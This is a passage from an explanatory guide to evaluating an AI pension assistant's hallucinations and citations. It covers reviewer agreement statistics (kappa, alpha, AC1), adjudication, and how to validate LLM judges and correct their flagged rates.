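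Sometimes the text supports the claim but the citation credits the wrong publisher. The Tow Center found that search tools sometimes linked to copies of news articles on sites such as Yahoo News, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. A user can still check the facts in the copy, but copies are riskier for a pension provider because staff may update the original guide but not the copy.

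### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also give a correct answer but cite an unrelated passage. If the pension assistant correctly gives the notice period as three months but cites the page on death benefits, a test that checks only answers won't detect the error. The claim isn't a hallucination if the current guide supports it, but the citation counts against precision, and the claim counts against recall unless another citation supports it.

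*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with long documents. Its 1,897 questions cover 711 PDF files in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages. A model had to answer each question and mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that contained the evidence. The strict score counts a question only if both the answer and the evidence are correct. The table shows results for five of the 20 models.

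| Model | Answer score | Answer and evidence both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost equal answer scores, but their strict scores are far apart. The gap between a model's two scores only roughly measures how often it gave a right answer with wrong evidence, because the answer score averages grades from 0 to 5, while the strict score counts questions.

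Marking the exact paragraph is a stricter test than most products require. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in more than 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%. Some citations that fail the strict score therefore point to the right page but the wrong place on it. A member reading a two-page leaflet would soon find the passage anyway, but she might not find it in a full-page table of transfer rates.

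Ma and colleagues decided which evidence was essential by hiding one piece at a time and asking a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they counted the hidden piece as essential. The process was automatic, and the evidence was itself gathered by models such as Gemini 3 Flash. This may have favoured other Gemini models, if they tend to pick the same passages.

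*DocAttriBench* (2026), a newer test of the same ability, relies more on people to check its evidence. Three annotators marked the evidence for a sample of questions and kept every valid location. This matters for pension documents, which often repeat a rule in a guide, a form and a letter. If the reference answer listed only the guide, a correct citation to the form would be marked wrong.

Wrong evidence is a particular risk when software adds the citations after the model has written the answer. The software looks for a passage that resembles the sentence, so it may match a sentence about three months' notice to a passage about three months' notice for something else. If the claim is false, the search may even find an outdated guide that agrees with it. Writing the citations together with the answer also has drawbacks. Onweller and colleagues report that *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*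 found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

Reviewers should judge both kinds of citation by the same standard, because the member only needs a passage that supports the claim. Engineers also need to know whether the model used that passage. They can test this by removing the guide from the collection and asking the question again. If the assistant still answers "three months", it probably relied on its training or on another document, and it may keep giving that answer after the provider changes the rule and updates the guide.

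## Measuring agreement among human reviewers

The pension provider's hallucination count, severity grades and citation scores depend on reviewers' judgement, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether an answer contains a hallucination. Before using the results, the provider should find out how often its reviewers disagreed and why.

### From guidelines to adjudication

Reviewers need written guidelines that define a hallucination and explain how to treat hedged statements and inferences. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, say good guidelines give examples and counterexamples for each label, and that writing them usually takes several rounds of trial labelling. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that only six gave examples in their guidelines and only 22 described any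 quality checks, such as training or a pilot.

In training, reviewers label answers from outside the test, compare their labels and clarify any unclear guidelines. They then label the test answers without seeing each other's labels or knowing which version produced each answer. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged medical answers without seeing each other's judgements or an automatic grader's. None of them had helped write the marking criteria, and a fourth physician settled disagreements.

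At least two people must label the same answers before anyone can measure agreement. To save money, a team can give everyone the same random portion of the test and divide up the rest. The reviewers also need enough time. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

The evaluator should calculate agreement before adjudication, because discussion removes the disagreements. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, reports the agreement between its two annotators after they labelled independently and before they settled their differences by consensus.

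### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1

Two reviewers read all 400 of the assistant's answers and marked an answer faulty if they found at least one hallucination in it. They could also have compared their labels claim by claim, but only if they had worked from the same list of claims.

| | Second reviewer: faulty | Second reviewer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: faulty | 30 | 18 | 48 |
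| First reviewer: sound | 14 | 338 | 352 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that received the same label from both reviewers:

(30 + 338) / 400 = 92%

This sounds impressive, but most answers are sound, so even careless reviewers would often agree. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two reviewers, corrects for this. The first reviewer marked 12% of answers as faulty and the second marked 11%. If they had chosen those answers at random, the agreement expected by chance would have been

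0.12 × 0.11 + 0.88 × 0.89 = 0.796

Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.920 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Negative values mean less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. The reviewers disagreed on 32 answers, or 8.0%. Two labels drawn at random from the pooled 800, of which 92 were "faulty", would differ 20.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.080 / 0.204 = 0.61. Alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa, a version for several reviewers that also pools their labels, than to Cohen's kappa, although James describes alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent in a case like this one. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only by a small-sample adjustment when every reviewer has labelled every item.

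Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. If *p* is the average share of answers that the reviewers marked as faulty, here 11.5%, the estimate for two labels is

2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.115 × 0.885 = 0.204

AC1 = (0.920 − 0.204) / (1 − 0.204) = 0.90

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this chance term cannot exceed 0.5. When nearly all answers have the same label, it is small and kappa's chance term is large.

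| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, alongside another measure | High whenever one label is much more common |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers who both label every answer | Falls when errors are rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, missing labels or ordered grades | Falls when errors are rare, and depends on how the evaluator scores near misses |
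| Gwet's AC1 | Overall agreement when agreement on sound answers matters as much as agreement on faulty ones | Can be high even if the reviewers label at random |

For severity grades, alpha can treat a disagreement between critical and minor as worse than one between critical and major.

All these statistics need an interval, because another 400 questions would give different values. A simple approximation for the standard error of kappa is

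√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) / (1 − 0.796) = 0.067

The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.74, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 0.05 either side would take about 2,700 answers.

### The prevalence paradox

The reviewers also recorded which answers contained a critical error. Both flagged the same three answers, each flagged three more that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 391.

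| | Any hallucination | Critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 98.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 65% | 50% |

Raw agreement and AC1 are higher for critical errors, while kappa is lower. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. When one label is very common, kappa can be low even when the reviewers agree on almost everything.

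The last row shows positive agreement, which measures how far the reviewers agreed on flagged answers. It is twice the number of answers both flagged, divided by the total number of flags. For critical errors it is 2 × 3 / (6 + 6) = 50%, so when one reviewer flagged a critical error, there was an even chance that the other had flagged it too. The 391 answers that nobody flagged don't affect this figure. When errors are rare, kappa is close to positive agreement, as it is here.

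A calculation with two hypothetical reviewers shows why kappa falls. Each reviewer finds 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

| Faulty answers in the test | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 12% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 78% |
| 1.5% | 96% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 38% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. In the last row, 15 of 1,000 answers would be faulty. Each reviewer would find 13 or 14 of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the 985 sound answers. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because most of each reviewer's flags would be false alarms, and the two reviewers would rarely raise the same ones.

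In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters checked question-and-answer pairs, and each approved 95.0% of them. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011 (interval −0.050 to 0.029), while AC1 was 0.894.

Two people who each approved 95% of the pairs at random would have an AC1 of 0.895. The published percentages imply that positive agreement on the rejected pairs was about 4%, so the raters rarely rejected the same pair. According to the paper, kappa cannot distinguish the raters' agreement from chance. The developers kept only pairs that both raters had approved, so disagreements made the final set smaller but didn't let rejected pairs into it.

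Kappa can also be uninformative when one reviewer uses only one label. If that reviewer never flags an answer, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero, no matter how many answers both reviewers consider sound. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

### Which statistic to trust

In the blog post *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet (2013) argued with Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, about an example of a rare disease. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people. Each diagnoses the disease in one person, but not the same person, so they agree on the other 998. Kappa is about −0.001 and AC1 is 0.998.

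Krippendorff considered the low value correct and called the test "totally unreliable" because the doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease. Gwet replied that a measure of agreement should be high when people agree on 998 cases out of 1,000, and that measuring how well a test detects a rare disease requires a different study. He added that kappa would be just as low if the disease were very common and the doctors agreed on 998 people who had it.

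For a release decision, Krippendorff's argument is more persuasive. The provider wants its reviewers to find the few faulty answers, and reviewers who never flagged the same one would be useless however often they agreed on sound ones. AC1 can be high even when reviewers fail in this way. *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini et al., 2025) reported AC1 values of 0.89 and 0.91 for three annotators checking Persian texts that language models had generated to contain hallucinations. A majority of annotators confirmed a hallucination in about 96% of the question-answering items and 98% of the summaries. Because nearly all the items received the same label, the high AC1 is weak evidence that the annotators could recognise the exceptions.

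Gwet is right, though, that a low kappa doesn't show how often reviewers agree. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative labels. For the provider's 400 answers, agreement is 65% on faulty answers and 95% on sound ones. Most managers would understand these figures more easily than a kappa of 0.61.

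The choice of statistic can even determine whether agreement appears to have improved. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that searched company filings for limits on borrowing. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six. Menzner and Leidner therefore recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting at least one other beside it. The provider could choose kappa and always show it with the four counts from its table, so that readers can calculate any other measure.

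### Adjudication and the errors both reviewers missed

Adjudicators examined every answer that at least one reviewer had flagged.

| Flagged by | Answers | Confirmed as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 30 | 30 |
| First reviewer only | 18 | 10 |
| Second reviewer only | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 62 | 48 |

The first reviewer found 40 of the 48 faulty answers, and the second found 38. The first reviewer flagged 48 answers in total, but eight of these were not faulty.

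Both reviewers may have missed some faulty answers. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives an idea of how many. The second reviewer found 30 of the 40 faulty answers that the first had found, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all faulty answers, their 38 must be 75% of the total:

40 × 38 / 30 = 51

The reviewers found 48 faulty answers between them, so they probably missed about three. Including these would raise the share of faulty answers from 12.0% to 12.7%.

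This estimate assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so that each is as likely to find a faulty answer the other missed as one the other found. In practice, some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose a test contains 40 answers with obvious errors and 40 with subtle ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each would find 44 faulty answers, including 34 that both found, and together they would find 54. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 44 × 44 / 34 ≈ 57 faulty answers, and so three missed, when the reviewers had actually missed 26.

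If one reviewer specialises in transfers and the other in death benefits, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also depends on the adjudicators recognising false alarms.

Mistakes that reviewers share, such as relying on the same outdated guide, are the hardest to detect. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* explains that no statistic based on the labels alone can reveal them, because two reviewers who correctly pass a sound answer produce the same labels as two who both miss an error. In that study, a statistical model estimated a less than 0.0001 probability that a filing contained a borrowing limit if all four systems had found none, but the model could not test whether the systems shared a blind spot.

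The provider therefore needs evidence beyond the two reviewers' labels. A pensions specialist could check a random sample of the 338 answers that neither reviewer flagged. A sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one missed answer if there were 26, but would have only a 38% chance of doing so if there were three. The provider could also add answers with known errors to the test, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they find.

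### Agreement in published studies

Reviewers agree most when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of answers to Arabic questions. For the first, two annotators labelled the responses of 17 language models using verified reference answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

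For the second set, two research assistants checked answers against references that experts had verified. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for a finer classification. A provider should expect reviewers to agree less on detailed error types than on whether an error exists.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports lower agreement on real conversations from 2023. Three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations, each with two questions and two replies. Fleiss' kappa was 0.59 for whether a reply contained a hallucination. The annotators had to judge replies to whatever users had asked, and a reply could count as a hallucination because it didn't address the question. A lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator then labelled another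 200 conversations alone, so errors in that second set are less likely to have been noticed.

Reference answers probably explain part of the gap between these studies, but the languages, definitions and annotators also differed. Published figures may also overstate agreement in general. In their survey, Schmidtová and colleagues found that 20 evaluations reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low, while 27 did not report it. They suggest that some researchers with poor agreement may have left it out.

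Even experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a more general standard. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes physicians' judgements of whether AI responses met criteria such as seeking missing context. Its developers reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion.

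The physicians were therefore unanimous on 77.5% of cases, which is above the developers' range. That range probably comes from a score that gives the less common label, "not met", as much weight as "met". Because 77% of the judgements were "met", 77.5% agreement corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.36, assuming that every case had two judges, as nearly all did.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

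Some reviewers flag more answers than others because they apply a stricter standard. This matters most when reviewers read different answers, since a version could look worse just because a strict reviewer received more of its answers.

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate strictness separately from the quality of the answers. In a simple version for yes-or-no labels,

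log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − α

where *P* is the probability that the reviewer flags the answer, θ measures how faulty the answer appears, and α measures how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything (it has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha). If θ is 0.5, a strict reviewer with an α of −1 has an 82% chance of flagging the answer, and a lenient one with an α of 1 has a 38% chance. A program estimates these values from all the labels, and can then compare versions as if every answer had gone to an equally strict reviewer. This works only if the reviewers have enough answers in common to link their scales.

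Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a fuller model that also included terms for the difficulty of each survey question and the steps of its rating scale. They applied it to ratings that people and nine language models gave to hateful comments. On a question about violence, agreement among the language models had an alpha of 0.76, but the scale's response options didn't work in the intended order. An agreement statistic alone would not have revealed this fault.

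A Rasch model would help the pension provider little, because its reviewers are about equally strict. They flagged 12% and 11% of answers, yet disagreed on 32 answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found a similar pattern in HealthBench, where differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

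Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the remaining variation came from physicians' own inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice. The provider can measure this in its own reviewers by having each one relabel 40 or 50 answers a few weeks later. Reviewers who often contradict their own earlier labels can't be expected to agree with each other.

### When the answer or the document is ambiguous

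Reviewers can disagree without either one making a mistake. Suppose the provider's guide allows members to retire early because of "serious ill health", and the assistant writes that they can do so "if they are too ill to work". One reviewer might accept this as a fair paraphrase, while the other flags it because some people who cannot do their current job could still do another, and the guide doesn't make clear whether they qualify.

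Adjudicators should therefore record why the reviewers disagreed as well as which label they chose.

| Reason for the disagreement | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| One reviewer overlooked a passage | Correct the label |
| The guidelines have no rule for this kind of claim | Add a rule, then relabel similar answers |
| The question leaves out something important | Decide whether the assistant should have asked for it |
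| The source document has two reasonable readings | Have a specialist clarify the document |

If reviewers disagree and a specialist can't settle the matter either, forcing a single label would make the result look more certain than it is. For example, if a test of 100 answers contains 10 clearly faulty ones and 4 that remain disputed, the evaluator should report that between 10% and 14% are faulty.

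HealthBench provides some evidence about which kinds of ambiguity cause disagreement. Physicians had separately classified many of its questions by the type of uncertainty involved. When information was missing or the wording was unclear, the physicians who judged the responses disagreed on 28.0% of cases. When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians readily agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know, but make different assumptions about a patient when details are missing.

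Adding the missing details would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. It could also make the test less realistic, so the provider should give its reviewers any facts it has about the member but leave her question as she wrote it.

### Testing the usual cut-offs

Organisations often set a minimum value for agreement, usually 0.60, 0.67 or 0.80. The values 0.60 and 0.80 come from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which agreement from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

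The provider's kappa of 0.61 meets the lowest cut-off, 0.60, but not the other two. If the reviewers had disagreed on one more answer, it would have fallen below 0.60. The interval from 0.48 to 0.74 includes both 0.60 and 0.67, so the test can't show whether the reviewers' true agreement is above or below either cut-off.

The result also depends on which statistic is used. The provider's AC1 of 0.90 passes all three cut-offs, but two people who each approved 95% of items at random would also pass, with an AC1 of 0.895. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch scale is unsuitable for AC1.

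A fixed cut-off for kappa isn't fair across tests either. The two invented reviewers who each found 90% of faulty answers had a kappa of 0.78 when half the answers were faulty and 0.36 when 1.5% were. With the same skill, they would pass a cut-off of 0.67 on the first test and fail even a cut-off of 0.60 on the second. A kappa below 0.60 is still a good reason to read the answers the reviewers disagreed on, but it doesn't show that the hallucination count is wrong.

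### Agreement in the release gate

A product should not fail a release gate because reviewers disagree about its answers. If a candidate version reduced the share of faulty answers from 12% to 1.5%, the invented reviewers' kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.36. A gate that required a kappa of 0.60 would block the better version. The requirement would also encourage the team to simplify the guidelines, for example by telling reviewers to flag an answer only if it directly contradicts a document. Agreement would rise, but reviewers would no longer count unsupported claims.

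Agreement should instead determine whether the provider can use the evaluation's results. If it is too low, the outcome should be what Zeloni and colleagues call "not evaluable". The provider then improves the guidelines and has reviewers label the answers again before deciding whether to promote the candidate. It should not promote the candidate in the meantime, because an unusable evaluation is not evidence that the candidate is safe.

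The provider can judge whether agreement is too low by checking whether the disagreements would change the decision. It calculates the share of faulty answers using the first reviewer's labels (12.0%), the second reviewer's (11.0%) and the adjudicated ones (12.0%). If all three shares are on the same side of the limit, the decision is the same whichever labels the provider uses, even though the reviewers disagreed on 32 answers. If the limit lies between 11% and 12%, the decision depends on the labels, and the provider needs more questions or clearer guidelines. When comparing two versions, the provider should calculate the difference between them with each set of labels and check whether the decision changes.

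The total can hide disagreement about critical errors. Each reviewer flagged six answers and adjudication confirmed six, but the reviewers had only three flagged answers in common. Positive agreement was 50%, so one reviewer is not enough for errors that could cost a member money. The provider should have at least two people check every answer for critical errors and send any answer that any reviewer flags to adjudication.

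Disagreement can occasionally reveal a fault in the product. If reviewers repeatedly disagree about what the assistant's answers on early retirement mean, members will probably misread them too. The provider should ask engineers to make those answers clearer, even if adjudicators find every claim correct.

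## Using a language model as the reviewer

Two people read all 400 answers in the pension provider's test, and adjudicators then re-examined 62. Few organisations can afford this for every candidate version. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can mark many more answers at little cost. The judge also makes mistakes, which the provider has to measure before it uses the results.

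### Setting up the judge

The provider has to give the judge a rubric and some evidence, and choose an output format and a threshold.

The rubric defines what counts as an error, and it needs a category for every fault that matters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge evaluating it could record failures only under intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes made a conversation fail, because the developers had never connected the judge's scores to the release gate. The gate flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

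The evidence is the material the judge receives with each question and answer. Like a human reviewer, the judge needs the current scheme rules as well as the passages the search found. Without documents, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

A fixed output format lets software read the verdicts. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) asked the reviewing model to give the exact sentence, an explanation, a level of harm and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each suspected hallucination in a medical answer. A person can check the verdict more quickly with the exact sentence. Zeloni and colleagues treat a missing or clearly out-of-range score as a fault in the judge and send the case to a person.

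Zeloni and colleagues pass an answer if the judge scores it at least 0.8 out of 1 for groundedness. A higher threshold would catch more faulty answers but also flag more sound ones.

### Validating the judge against people

Suppose the provider collects 300 answers from this and earlier versions. After adjudication, human reviewers label 100 as faulty and 200 as sound. The judge then marks all 300 without seeing those labels.

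| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes, here 190 / 200 = 0.95.

The Matthews correlation combines all four counts. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong:

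(80 × 190 − 20 × 10) / √(100 × 200 × 90 × 210) = 0.77

The numbers under the square root are the row and column totals. A judge can't get a high correlation by passing every answer, even if nearly all the answers are sound.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen faulty one. It is calculated from the scores without applying a threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two sound answers score 0.80 and 0.95, and three faulty ones score 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. The sound answer has the better score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A judge with a high AUROC can still give poor verdicts if the threshold is too high or too low.

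The validation set needs plenty of both faulty and sound answers. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 cases before a judge can influence a release decision. At least 30% of the cases must be in the smaller class, and some must be borderline. They accept 30 cases for a rough check, but if only ten of those were faulty, a measured sensitivity of 0.80 could be wrong by about 0.25 in either direction.

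The judge's results also need to be compared with those of human reviewers. Of the provider's 400 test answers, 48 are faulty, and this judge would flag about 38 of them, along with about 18 sound answers. Scoring the two reviewers against the adjudicated labels in the same way would provide the comparison.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa with adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
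| Second reviewer | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The judge finds about as many faulty answers as a reviewer does but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Its kappa of 0.70 measures agreement with labels that adjudicators have corrected, while the reviewers' kappa of 0.61 measures agreement between two people who both make errors, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge outperforms the reviewers.

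The table can also understate the judge's accuracy, because adjudicators examined only answers that a human reviewer had flagged. If the judge flagged an error that both people missed, it would count as a false alarm. Adjudicators should therefore examine the judge's flags as well.

### Tests of judges

Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, documents and answers. Each judge marked the same 1,200 items, 100 from each of 12 datasets. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.603 (interval 0.570 to 0.634), not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807).

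The cheap judge's output showed no sign of this, since every reply had the right format and a plausible explanation. No threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a Matthews correlation above 0.17.

GPT-4o's results varied greatly between datasets. At the threshold of 0.8, its Matthews correlation ranged from 0.040 on the emanual dataset to 0.618 on msmarco. On delucionqa, its AUROC was 0.800 but its correlation was only 0.166, so it ranked the answers well and the threshold was probably wrong for that material. With 100 items per dataset, small differences mean little, but the gap between the extremes is too large to be chance. A pension provider can't assume that a judge validated on another subject will work on pensions.

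The reference labels in RAGBench also came from language models calibrated against human labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Both judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones have done better in some tests. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three human annotators marked answers to questions about little-known subjects. They agreed on 90% to 93% of answers, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88.

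*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether sources supported claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of claims and with another on 95%. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 82% and 94%, respectively. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Each model's measured accuracy therefore depended partly on which person supplied the labels.

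### How the rubric's wording changes the result

A capable judge can still apply the wrong definition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automated labels with human ones for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. A person labelled an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false detail. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

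The judges marked the answers under different rubrics. One required them to look for anything the short reference answer did not support, and another matched the human definition of a hallucination. The table gives the total errors across all 900 answers, of which the person had labelled 401 as hallucinations and 499 as sound.

| Judge | Rubric | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
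| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported by the reference | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Contradicted or false | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported by the reference | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Contradicted or false | 54 | 58 |

Under the first rubric, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the sound answers, mostly because they added true details that were missing from the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instruction less literally. Lengthening the second rubric did not consistently improve the results, so the rubric's definition mattered more than the length of the instructions.

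The pension provider does want to count unsupported claims, so the stricter wording suits it, but only if the judge receives all the relevant documents. A judge given only an expert's one-line answer, "three months", would flag a correct statement about the retirement form even though the guide supports it.

Judges can also disagree when given identical instructions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues had three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, mark answers to mental health questions. The judges recorded, for example, whether an answer recommended visiting a clinic. Their average kappa was 0.118. The Llama judge marked nearly every answer as recommending a visit, while the other two were much stricter.

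These differences reversed one conclusion. On the same set of answers, the OLMo judge found significantly more recommendations to visit a clinic when the patient's message lacked detail than when it was detailed, while the Qwen judge found significantly fewer. A reader who saw only one judge's results could not have learned of this disagreement from the margin of error, which accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of judge. The study had no human labels for these answers, so it can't establish which judge was right. The three models are also much weaker than current ones.

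### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of answers a judge flags usually differs from the share that are faulty. On the provider's test, the judge would flag 56 of 400 answers, or 14%, although only 12% are faulty. If the provider knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for the difference.

Let *t* be the true share of faulty answers, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the faulty answers and a share 1 − *c* of the sound ones, so the flagged rate is

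*f* = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *f* = (*s* + *c* − 1) × *t* + 1 − *c*, and therefore

*t* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the provider,

*t* = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%

The result needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity as well as in the flagged rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for LLM judges. Without its small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

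√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

where *n* is the number of test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty answers in the validation set. With 400, 200 and 100, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 6% to 18%.

Human labels alone would have given a narrower interval, about 8% to 16%, if people had labelled 300 randomly chosen answers from the candidate. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, the judge's interval would only become about as narrow, because its specificity would still be uncertain.

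Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to doing so. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini already gave an advantage.

The correction works worst for rare errors. Only six of the provider's 400 answers contain a critical error. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for critical errors would flag about five of these six, along with 20 other answers. Misestimating its specificity by 0.01 would shift the corrected rate by 1.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the true rate of 1.5%. The correction can also produce a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar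 comments in scientific reviews, set negative rates to zero.

For critical errors, the judge is more useful as an extra reader. Adjudicators could look at the 25 or so answers it flags, as well as those the human reviewers flag.

### A worse version that looks better

The provider could save money by using the same validation results for every later version. This is safe only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a new version's writing style can change them. Suppose the next version writes longer, more confident answers, with its errors buried in the middle. Its true rate of faulty answers is 15%, up from 12%, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The flagged rate is then

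0.60 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 9% + 4.25% = 13.25%

The flagged rate has fallen from 14% to 13.25%, so the worse version looks better. Correcting it with the old sensitivity makes matters worse:

(0.1325 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 11%

The provider would believe that the share of faulty answers had dropped from 12% to 11%. The formula gives the correct share, 0.0825 / 0.55 = 15%, if the provider uses the new sensitivity of 0.60, but it can learn that sensitivity only by having people label some of the new version's answers.

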